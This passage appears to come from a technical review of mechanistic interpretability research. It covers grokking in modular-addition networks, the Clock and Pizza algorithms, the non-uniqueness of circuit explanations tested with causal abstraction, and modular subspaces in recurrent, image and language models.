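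This is good evidence that the frequencies belong to the network, because they explain measurements from thousands of epochs that weren't used to find them. The explanation is retrospective, since the frequencies came from the finished network and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would happen. Barez and colleagues nevertheless call grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose that a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The change during grokking fits that definition closely, whether or not "understanding" is the right word for it.

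### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and found evidence of another. For *p* = 59, they compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so it always gave both inputs the same weight. Both networks usually placed the numbers on circles, but the one with constant attention lacked the component that was supposed to do the multiplying in step 2.

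Their alternative, the Pizza, averages the two points instead. In the example with *p* = 5, the pairs 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all give 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. But a midpoint close to the centre is hard to assign to a line. The Pizza's scores are therefore the Clock's multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos *w*(*a*−*b*)/2|.

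| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 1 | 72° | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 252° (opposite 72°) | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 72° | 1 | 0.31 |

The two accounts make different predictions about which sums the network will do worse on. The right answer's score depended heavily on the difference between *a* and *b* in the constant-attention network, as the Pizza predicts, and much less in the standard transformer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each network's embedding, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, while the standard transformer's accuracy didn't vary with the difference.

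They also fitted both formulas to the output scores of the constant-attention network after isolating each of its three main circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a good fit and concluded that the network was a somewhat noisy Clock.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at various points between constant and standard. The type changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many had no circles by the researchers' test, which only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones passed. But the test was strict, and some of the networks that failed it had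 patterns resembling Lissajous curves, which are combinations of waves. Training therefore doesn't reliably produce a clean circle, though networks without one may still use waves.

### Are these really two algorithms?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that the split was a mistake. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one more abstract procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that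 are neighbours on its circle, and the groups from several circles have only the right answer in common. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of *p* is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others, and the number in trained networks grew at about that rate.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the input to each first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, and found a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* that were added, not multiplied. They also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For the frequency they plotted, the inputs to its neurons formed a flat disc, as the Pizza requires, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of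 networks, those with standard attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable in which number pairs activated their neurons most.

Much of the evidence from Nanda and colleagues is compatible with this. They fitted products of waves to the neurons' outputs, and the ReLU can create such products from sums. Zhong and colleagues show that a network can do this by building absolute values from ReLUs, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. It is unclear whether attention does the multiplying, but Nanda and colleagues did find two heads that seemed to multiply waves of the same frequency, which gives the older account some direct support on this point.

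The new geometry also doesn't remove the difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs. Their measure is low when the right answer's score depends mainly on the difference between *a* and *b*. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. Two networks can have similar first-layer inputs and still process them differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the Clock and the Pizza as separate solutions, so the field hasn't settled on the unified view.

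Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to a standard graph-search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures and still call the same method. At that level of detail, they have a good case that the networks share an algorithm. Further patching experiments could answer the more detailed question of whether attention or the ReLU does the multiplying. All sides agree on the frequencies and on the waves in *a* + *b* − *c* at the output.

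### From addition to other operations

Addition modulo *p* is an example of a *group*, a set whose elements combine under certain rules. Shuffles of a deck of cards form another, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. Irreducible representations generalize frequencies to any finite group by turning its elements into matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn every group by composing these matrices. Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions, but found circuits built on *cosets*, which divide a group into equal-sized classes, as remainders divide the whole numbers. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will cover all these cases, but they hadn't tested the groups in between.

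*Math for AI safety* (2026) sides with the account based on representations. It distinguishes the theorem that the algorithm gives correct answers from the empirical finding that trained networks use it. The representations a network uses vary with its random starting weights, and researchers still find out which ones it uses only after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of how training produces these representations to arbitrary finite groups, for networks that train on the complete table.

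A network can look disorganised because researchers have listed its inputs in an unhelpful order. Earlier researchers looked for waves in transformers trained on multiplication modulo a prime and reported that the networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* instead writes the numbers as powers of a single base and orders them by exponent, which turns multiplication into addition on a circle. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2². Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the cycle has length four. The answer is therefore 2¹, or 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

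When *p* isn't prime, some numbers have no such exponent. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studied networks trained on multiplication with both prime and non-prime *p*. Individual attention values differed between training runs, but their coarse block pattern stayed the same. Similarly, networks trained on addition develop the same type of part across runs, though the particular parts differ.

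### Why waves describe this network so well

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. This is the best reply to a sceptic, who could say that researchers see waves because they apply Fourier transforms. Raising *a* by 1 always moves the answer one place round the circle, so the statistics of the data consist of shifts. Waves are the patterns that a shift changes only by a constant factor. As a result, when a two-layer network starts with small weights, the equations for its training separate approximately into one small set per frequency. The same method predicted which frequency would appear in a network trained on a different operation, XOR, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

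He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. All the frequencies in a neuron grow at once, but the one that starts out large, with its input and output waves well aligned, grows faster and faster until it dominates. The random starting weights determine which frequency dominates, which is why different runs produce different frequencies.

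They also took a finished network, with *p* = 23, and swapped its ReLU for other functions without retraining. With the absolute value or the square, it still got every sum right, but with a linear function or a cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly what guessing would give. Their account explains this difference. Neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread phases (starting points of their waves), so the part of the function that changes sign with its input cancels out across them. The linear function and the cube consist entirely of that part.

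Conditions here are also unusually favourable, because the task has an exact symmetry and a known solution, and researchers can check every possible input. Weight decay removes much of what doesn't fit that solution. Wang and colleagues trained networks on data in which 10% of the labels were random. A network without weight decay memorised everything and got none of the unseen pairs right, while one with a moderate amount generalised without fitting the false labels. These conditions are rare in language models, even when the models represent a quantity along a curve.

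### What the description leaves out

The five-frequency description captures most of the network's behavior, but not all of it. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with the best-fitting sum of five waves, the loss fell to a fifth of its original value. This supports their account of the algorithm, but a perfect description would have reproduced the network's small errors instead of removing them. The waves explain 95% of the variance in the scores, and 79 of the 512 neurons don't fit a single frequency well.

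He and colleagues explain one systematic error of this kind. Each neuron's contribution in their network includes the square of the Pizza's distance factor, and these squares don't cancel when the contributions are added together, so the wrong answers 2*a* and 2*b* score higher than other wrong answers. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, these are 1 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 4 + 4). If both available frequencies contribute equally, the right answer, 2, scores 1.5 on their scale, while 1 and 3 each score 0.25, and 0 and 4 each score −1. The pure Clock gives all four wrong answers the same score. Including the squared factor improves the prediction without changing the frequencies, so the Clock's simpler formula counts as an idealisation in this respect.

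The angle-adding algorithm also doesn't describe the network before it generalises, and wouldn't lead anyone to expect how the network memorises its training data. He and colleagues found that their network first memorised pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs without a mirror image fell to zero, and it memorised those only later.

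### Are the frequencies modules?

Groups of neurons, rather than single neurons, handle each frequency. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 44 neurons mainly served frequency 14. In the network of He and colleagues, a single neuron's answer is noisy until the rest of its group cancels the noise. But the groups are well separated. If we sort the 433 well-fitted neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network by frequency, each group affects the output almost entirely through the sine and cosine of its own frequency. In Simon's terms, this part of the network is nearly decomposable. The separation is weaker earlier in the network, where two of the four attention heads carry all five frequencies.

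If a module is a part with one job, whether this network has modules depends on what counts as a job. Each group of neurons comes close to being a module for computing the wave at one frequency, since an experimenter can remove that wave from the output and leave the other four intact. But no group is a module for a particular sum, such as 3 + 4, because every frequency contributes to every sum. In a pure Clock, removing frequency 14 would narrow the right answer's lead by the same amount for all 12,769 input pairs, so removing frequencies could not produce a double dissociation between sums.

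## Many perfect explanations of one small network

Researchers could tell the Clock from the Pizza because they had both descriptions and could work out where the predictions differed. Usually nobody knows how many other descriptions of a network would pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this with networks so small that they could list candidate explanations and test each one. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can single out one set of parameter values. Here it means that only one explanation satisfies the chosen criteria.

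Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

### Two formulas for one function

Different formulas can compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, through different intermediate steps. The *not-both* formula checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and gives 1 if only the first check is true. The *only-one* formula checks whether A is 1 and B is 0, and whether B is 1 and A is 0, and gives 1 if either check is true.

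| A | B | At least one | Both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the same output for every input but compute different intermediate values, so nobody could tell from inputs and outputs alone which one a system uses.

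A network even smaller than the one Méloux and colleagues trained can compute XOR. It has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(A + B)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$. Its output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1. With both inputs off, both neurons give 0. With one on, they give 1 and 0, and with both on, 2 and 1. The outputs are therefore 0, 1 and 0, as XOR requires.

### Causal abstraction, step by step

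*Causal abstraction* is a formal way of asking whether a network uses a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the algorithm and the network as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for calculating some from others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables always has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. Testing the not-both formula on the small network takes four steps:

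1. Pair each intermediate variable with its own neurons. Here "at least one" goes with $h_1$ and "both" goes with $h_2$.
2. Choose a rule for reading activations as values. Here anything above 0.5 means 1.
3. Pick a *base* input and a *source* input. Run the formula on the base, but give one variable the value it would have on the source. Do the same in the network by copying the paired neuron's activation from the source run. This swap is an *interchange intervention*, a kind of activation patching.
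4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for every pair of inputs. The share of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Suppose the base has both inputs on, the source has only A on, and we swap the variable "both". In the formula, "at least one" stays at 1 and "both" drops to 0, so the output changes from 0 to 1. In the network, $h_1$ stays at 2 and $h_2$ drops to 0, so the output is 2, which counts as 1. The outputs match, even though no real input gives the activations 2 and 0. They also match for every other combination of base and source, whichever variable we swap, so the accuracy is 100%.

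The only-one formula fails on this network because the hidden activations are the same whether only A or only B is on, and no rule could tell from them which input it was. The formula would fit a different network, with hidden neurons $\text{ReLU}(A - B)$ and $\text{ReLU}(B - A)$, whose sum is also XOR. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input.

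Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a *translation*, which re-describes a layer in new coordinates, for example by rotating its axes. The experimenter makes the swap in the new coordinates and then translates back. In one experiment they describe, a network had to detect whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the answers. Researchers couldn't find sets of neurons that fitted this algorithm, but they found a fit after rotating a hidden layer.

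### Counting the explanations

Interpretability researchers can look for a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both on their XOR network.

The researchers searched for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and running what was left as a separate network. They scored each circuit by its *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. They found 85 circuits with an error of zero.

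They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each circuit. An assignment is a *consistent mapping* if two ways of computing each neuron's value agree. The first runs the network up to that neuron and reads its activation as 0 or 1. The second reads the neurons that feed into it as 0s and 1s and applies the gate. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent mappings each, more than 45,000 in total.

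When they started from algorithms, they tested only two candidate formulas. Both fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 different places where a formula fitted this well, not counting mappings that another mapping already covered.

When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network grew from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers could practically check only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

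Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more to do has less spare capacity. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations for their size. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Differing circuits have turned up in language models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that such circuits are interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that they aren't.

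### How different are the explanations?

These totals overstate the problem, because many of the explanations are closely related. Méloux and colleagues describe another XOR network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In half of them, one neuron is a "not both" gate and its neighbour is a "neither" gate. In the other half, the two gates are swapped.

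The thresholds in the list show how this is possible. The first neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when one is on, and highest when neither is. Dividing its activations at −0.003 separates "both" from the other two cases, and dividing them at 0.321 separates "neither" from the rest. The second neuron also has three levels. Each neuron therefore tracks how many inputs are on, and the rival interpretations arise because the researchers allowed only two values per neuron. A description with three values per neuron would cover both interpretations.

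The interchange test left far fewer candidates, with only four of 56 possible XOR formulas fitting this network, in 12 mappings altogether. Two of the four are versions of the not-both formula that differ only in whether one variable stands for "both" or "not both", and the same neuron serves for either. The other two also differ only in their labels, and both add a redundant step, checking that at least one input is on after already establishing that exactly one is. All 12 mappings use the same first-layer neuron to detect "both" or its opposite, and the other two neurons in that layer to detect "at least one" or its opposite.

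Someone could therefore make a fairly specific claim about this network without choosing among the 12. The count alone would not reveal this, so it makes sense to ask what rival explanations have in common before concluding that they undermine one another. Still, 12 is a small number. Another batch of small networks trained on logic gates averaged about ten mappings by the interchange test but 107,000 interpretations by the consistency test, and nobody has sorted those into families.

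### When the mapping can be anything

The translation step creates a bigger problem. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit the translation to simple changes such as rotating a layer's axes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it, under fairly mild conditions. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must give every input a different activation vector and must still be able to lead to every output. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in the right order.

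Such a flexible translation can succeed because different inputs produce different activation vectors. It can recover the input from the activations and compute any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, it can produce an activation vector that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The only-one formula failed on the small XOR network because A alone and B alone had the same activations. Larger networks seldom lose information like this, and Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost never do.

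The result depends on placing no limits on the translation. If translations must be linear, the theorem no longer applies, but researchers then have to assume that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because evidence is growing that networks store some information in other ways, and researchers have no agreed rule for how flexible a translation should be.

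They also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They tested language models with random weights on a task that requires completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. These models can't do the task, yet a flexible translation matched them to an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy. The accuracy of a linear translation more closely followed the model's own progress during training, which suggests that it depended more on what the model had learned. The flexible translation failed on names that weren't in its training data.

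In debates about the mind, Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical object performs almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all of these algorithms, because the translation lets an experimenter control the outputs, but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does it by checking whether the two items in each pair match, she should also be able to do it with a pair of arrows. A good explanation lets us predict that, while a translation fitted to shapes and faces may not.

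This reply rightly emphasizes the test on unseen names, because the flexible translation failed that test. It also means that 100% accuracy on familiar kinds of input is weak evidence by itself.

Restricting researchers to linear translations doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used translations only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for a "carry the one" variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B as it added two-digit numbers. For 27 + 64, switching off the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a two-dimensional subspace in which swaps like this worked well. But when they removed the subspace, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%.

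Their explanation is that one direction in the subspace separates sums that carry from sums that don't, while another changes the answer by ten. The translation joins the two directions, so a swap along the first also moves the model along the second, although the model doesn't normally connect them. The ablation isn't conclusive, because other components may have compensated for the removal. Still, the example shows that uniqueness wouldn't be enough, because the only mapping to pass the test could still describe a connection that the experimenter created.

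### Explanations as surrogates for stated questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because a standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability researchers need similar safeguards, and proposes treating an explanation as a *surrogate model*, a simpler stand-in for the network, used to answer a stated set of causal questions about it.

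Researchers would specify three things in advance: the questions and how much each one matters (μ), the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation *e* is then its average error over the questions *q*:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ \text{the answer } e \text{ gives to } q)\right]$$

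Whether a single explanation has the lowest error depends on these choices as well as on the network. The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input to two nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Simplicity doesn't determine which of the two one-node circuits is right, but asking more questions can show that neither is.

| Description | Normal output for inputs 0 and 1 | Input 0, left node forced to 1 | Input 0, right node forced to 1 |
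| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full network | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left node only | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right node only | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both nodes | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the only question is what the network normally outputs, all three circuits are perfect. If researchers also ask what happens when they force a node to 1, only the circuit with both nodes is still perfect. In cases like this one, where some explanation is perfect, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. When several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

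It also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. In one example, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did better than chance at every layer. But similar classifiers also worked on 100 randomised copies of BERT, and the real model's advantage was not statistically significant at any layer.

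Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but the choice is visible, as it is when a diagram's key is stated in advance. Finding the right questions is also harder in practice than in the example, where the authors already knew about both pathways.

### Should researchers insist on one explanation?

One response is to make the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out by showing that they have no causal role. That would disqualify both single-node circuits in the example above. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, require that the explanation of each part be enough to reconstruct what that part does, to within a chosen tolerance. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. The reconstruction requirement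 rules out explanations that get the output right for the wrong reasons, but an explanation's length depends on the vocabulary allowed. In the network with three-level neurons, "counts the inputs that are on" is short only if the vocabulary includes counting.

Another response is to combine different tests. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework from cognitive neuroscience in which researchers check an explanation at several levels and against several criteria. The carry variable in Llama shows why this helps, since it passed an interchange test but did badly in an ablation. Testing on unfamiliar inputs would add a third kind of evidence, and the flexible translation for names failed on such inputs. The tests have to be able to fail for different reasons, though, because more interchange tests on similar prompts would still have missed the problem.

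A pragmatist can instead accept several explanations and ask only whether each helps with prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The comparison fits the relabelled XOR formulas, where "both" in one is "not both" in the other, but not the left-node and right-node circuits, whose predictions differ once someone forces a node to 1. Someone who wanted to control the network by disabling the left node would need to know about the right one.

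Non-uniqueness is therefore mainly evidence that the tests are weak, not that networks lack definite mechanisms. A trained network's weights are fixed, and each further intervention has a definite result that can eliminate some of the rival explanations. But even a circuit with zero error, or an algorithm with perfect interchange accuracy, remains a useful fiction by the standard set out earlier until researchers have compared it with rivals on new interventions. Meanwhile, they can claim whatever the surviving explanations share, such as the neuron that detects "both" in all 12 mappings.

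Some descriptions will turn out to be fictions in the stronger sense of being false. For example, it is false, taken literally, to call a three-level neuron a "not both" gate, because its activation also differs between one input being on and neither being on. The label can still give correct predictions wherever that difference doesn't affect the output.

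## Modules in a recurrent network that no single neuron reveals

Labels such as "not both" describe neurons one at a time, and a researcher who looks only at single neurons can also miss parts that a network really has. Suppose a network computes two quantities, *x* and *y*, for two unrelated jobs, and stores them in two neurons:

$$n_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

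Each neuron responds to both quantities. With *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, the activations are 2.83 and 1.41, and later layers can recover *x* as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and *y* as (n₁ − n₂)/√2. If an experimenter sets n₁ to zero, these formulas give *x* = 1 and *y* = −1. Setting n₂ to zero instead gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 2. Removing either neuron disrupts both jobs, so the network seems to have no modules.

But *x* lies along one diagonal of the activation space and *y* along the other. Subtracting the activation vector's component along *x*'s diagonal leaves the neurons at 0.71 and −0.71, which gives *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Subtracting the component along the other diagonal removes only *y*. The network therefore has two modules, at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. This isn't superposition, because there are as many neurons as quantities.

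### Networks that looked non-modular

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at each time step, so it can accumulate evidence or hold a memory. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks borrowed from neuroscience. In networks that used softplus, a smoothed ReLU whose output is always positive, the neurons formed clusters. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) recount in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that silencing a cluster impaired performance only on tasks that shared a particular computation. Networks that used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, seemed to have no such clusters.

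Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained new networks of both types, each with 256 neurons, on 11 of these tasks. They concentrated on two tasks with no computation in common. In Anti, the network sees one stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. For each neuron, they measured how much its activity varied across the trials of each task, and compared the two variances:

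$$\text{FTV} = \frac{\text{Var}_{\text{Anti}} - \text{Var}_{\text{DM1}}}{\text{Var}_{\text{Anti}} + \text{Var}_{\text{DM1}}}$$

A neuron scores 1 or −1 if it varies in only one of the two tasks, and 0 if it varies equally in both. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

### Three ways to divide a network

Saha and colleagues apply a matrix *Q* to the activation vector *h* and split the result into blocks:

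$$z = Qh = [z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}]$$

One block is for task A, one is for task B, and a residual block holds everything else. What counts as a module depends on which matrices are allowed. A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons. A *rotation* can put the blocks along any directions at right angles to each other, like the diagonals in the example. An *invertible linear map* can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit, so the directions don't have to be at right angles. Each family of matrices includes the previous one, if reflections count as rotations.

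To see why the last family might be necessary, suppose that n₁ = *x* + 0.6*y* and n₂ = 0.8*y*. With *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, the activations are 3.6 and 0.8. Setting n₂ to zero removes *y*, but n₁ still includes 0.6 from *y*, so the activations now represent *x* as 3.6. No rotation lets us remove each quantity without changing the other, because the directions for *x* and *y* are 53 degrees apart instead of 90. A linear map can compute *x* = n₁ − 0.75n₂ and *y* = 1.25n₂. We can then set *y* to zero and convert back, which gives activations of 3 and 0 and leaves *x* at 3.

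### Training the map and scoring the result

The researchers recorded the network's activations on both tasks, then trained *Q* together with two linear readouts, one to answer task A from block A alone and the other to answer task B from block B alone. This rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task, without directly penalising it for containing information about the other. However, every 100 epochs they also estimated how selectively each block affected its task, and they kept the best version.

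They then tested the blocks by ablation on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, they applied *Q*, set one block to zero, converted back, and let the network continue. Their *double dissociation index* is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative.

They also trained ten tanh networks on a different task. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicating which to report. The average accuracies illustrate how the index works.

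| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing would be right half the time, even a perfect separation would normally score only about 0.37. Removing the residual block harms both tasks, so the network must have, in addition to the two modules, machinery that both tasks use or that duplicates some of their information.

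### What the maps found

For Anti and DM1, the index depended on both the activation function and the kind of map.

| Division | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons sorted by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response in these tasks counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responded in random directions would be right a fifth of the time. Since the intact networks were more than 95% accurate, the softplus scores are close to the most that anyone could expect. The tanh networks separate less cleanly, but they do separate, and grouping their neurons reveals almost none of this. (A linear map could in principle do at least as well as any rotation, so the small decrease from 0.73 to 0.70 probably comes from an imperfect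 search.)

Driscoll and colleagues had already argued that tanh networks contain clusters that don't line up with neurons. They reasoned that computations that might interfere need subspaces at right angles to each other. When activations can't be negative and training also discourages high activity, the easiest way to get such subspaces is to use different neurons for each computation, because two patterns of non-negative activations are at right angles only if no neuron is active in both. When activations can be negative, as in tanh networks, two patterns can use the same neurons and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are.

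But the activation function may affect more than alignment. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* compares recurrent networks on two other tasks and reports that the activity of tanh networks followed different paths from that of ReLU and sigmoid networks, which resembled each other. A tanh network may therefore have learned a somewhat different solution, not just a rotated version of a softplus network's solution.

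### Did the search create the modules?

A sceptic could object that Saha and colleagues trained a map to pull two tasks apart and then announced that the tasks were separate. The flexible translations that Sutter and colleagues used show that this is a serious worry, since they matched an algorithm even to language models with random weights. Saha and colleagues ran several controls:

| Test | Index |
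| --- | --- |
| Motion and colour, learned map | 0.261 |
| Motion and colour, random maps with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Motion and colour, maps trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| DM1 and the same task with a delay, best result | 0.052 |
| DM1 and a version with a distracting second input, best result | 0.048 |

The random maps show that flexibility alone doesn't produce a dissociation. The shuffled answers are less informative because they bear no relation to the network's activity. The last two rows are the most convincing because the search had real answers to learn from. Even its best result across all the settings the researchers tried couldn't separate tasks that share a computation. This agrees with Driscoll and colleagues, who studied how activity evolves in such networks and found, for example, that several tasks that require remembering a direction used the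 same ring of stable states to store it.

These controls rule out the simplest version of the objection. But an ablation that uses a skewed map can do more than remove information. In the example with directions 53 degrees apart, *x* = 1 and *y* = −1 give the activations (0.4, −0.8), and removing *x* gives a longer vector, (−0.6, −0.8). The damage might therefore come from putting the network in a new state. After a rotation, setting a block to zero cannot lengthen the vector, so the rotation's score of 0.37 is stronger evidence of modules in the tanh networks than the linear map's 0.47. The evidence from the motion and colour networks is more open to this objection, because only the linear maps separated those tasks.

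The accuracy threshold could also hide damage, as the threshold of 0.6 did in the network with three overlapping features. An ablation that shifted every response by 20 degrees could count as harmless. A better test would be an interchange intervention, in which copying one block from another trial should produce that trial's answer and leave performance on the second task unchanged.

### Images and sentences

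Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. They trained the maps on matched examples, such as a scene repainted in another style, or a sentence paired with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence that has the same grammar. They tested the subspaces by *retrieval*, checking whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence in each subspace shared the property that subspace was meant to capture.

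In Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style block shared an image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. With a rotation, the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with a permutation they were close to 1, where 1 means no separation. Most other image models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family the ratios stayed below 1.3 even with the linear map.

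In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the linear map's meaning block found a sentence's grammatical match 6% as often as the syntax block did. The syntax block found paraphrases 34% as often as the meaning block did. The paraphrases often shared words with the original, which made them easier to match by meaning.

These results show what information someone can extract from each block, but not whether the model uses it. For example, Saha and colleagues found single directions in the motion and colour networks that predicted the strength of the motion and colour evidence, accounting for about 77% of the variance, yet removing those directions changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Their definition of functional modularity requires a double dissociation under ablation, and they call behavioural tests of the image and language subspaces a natural next step.

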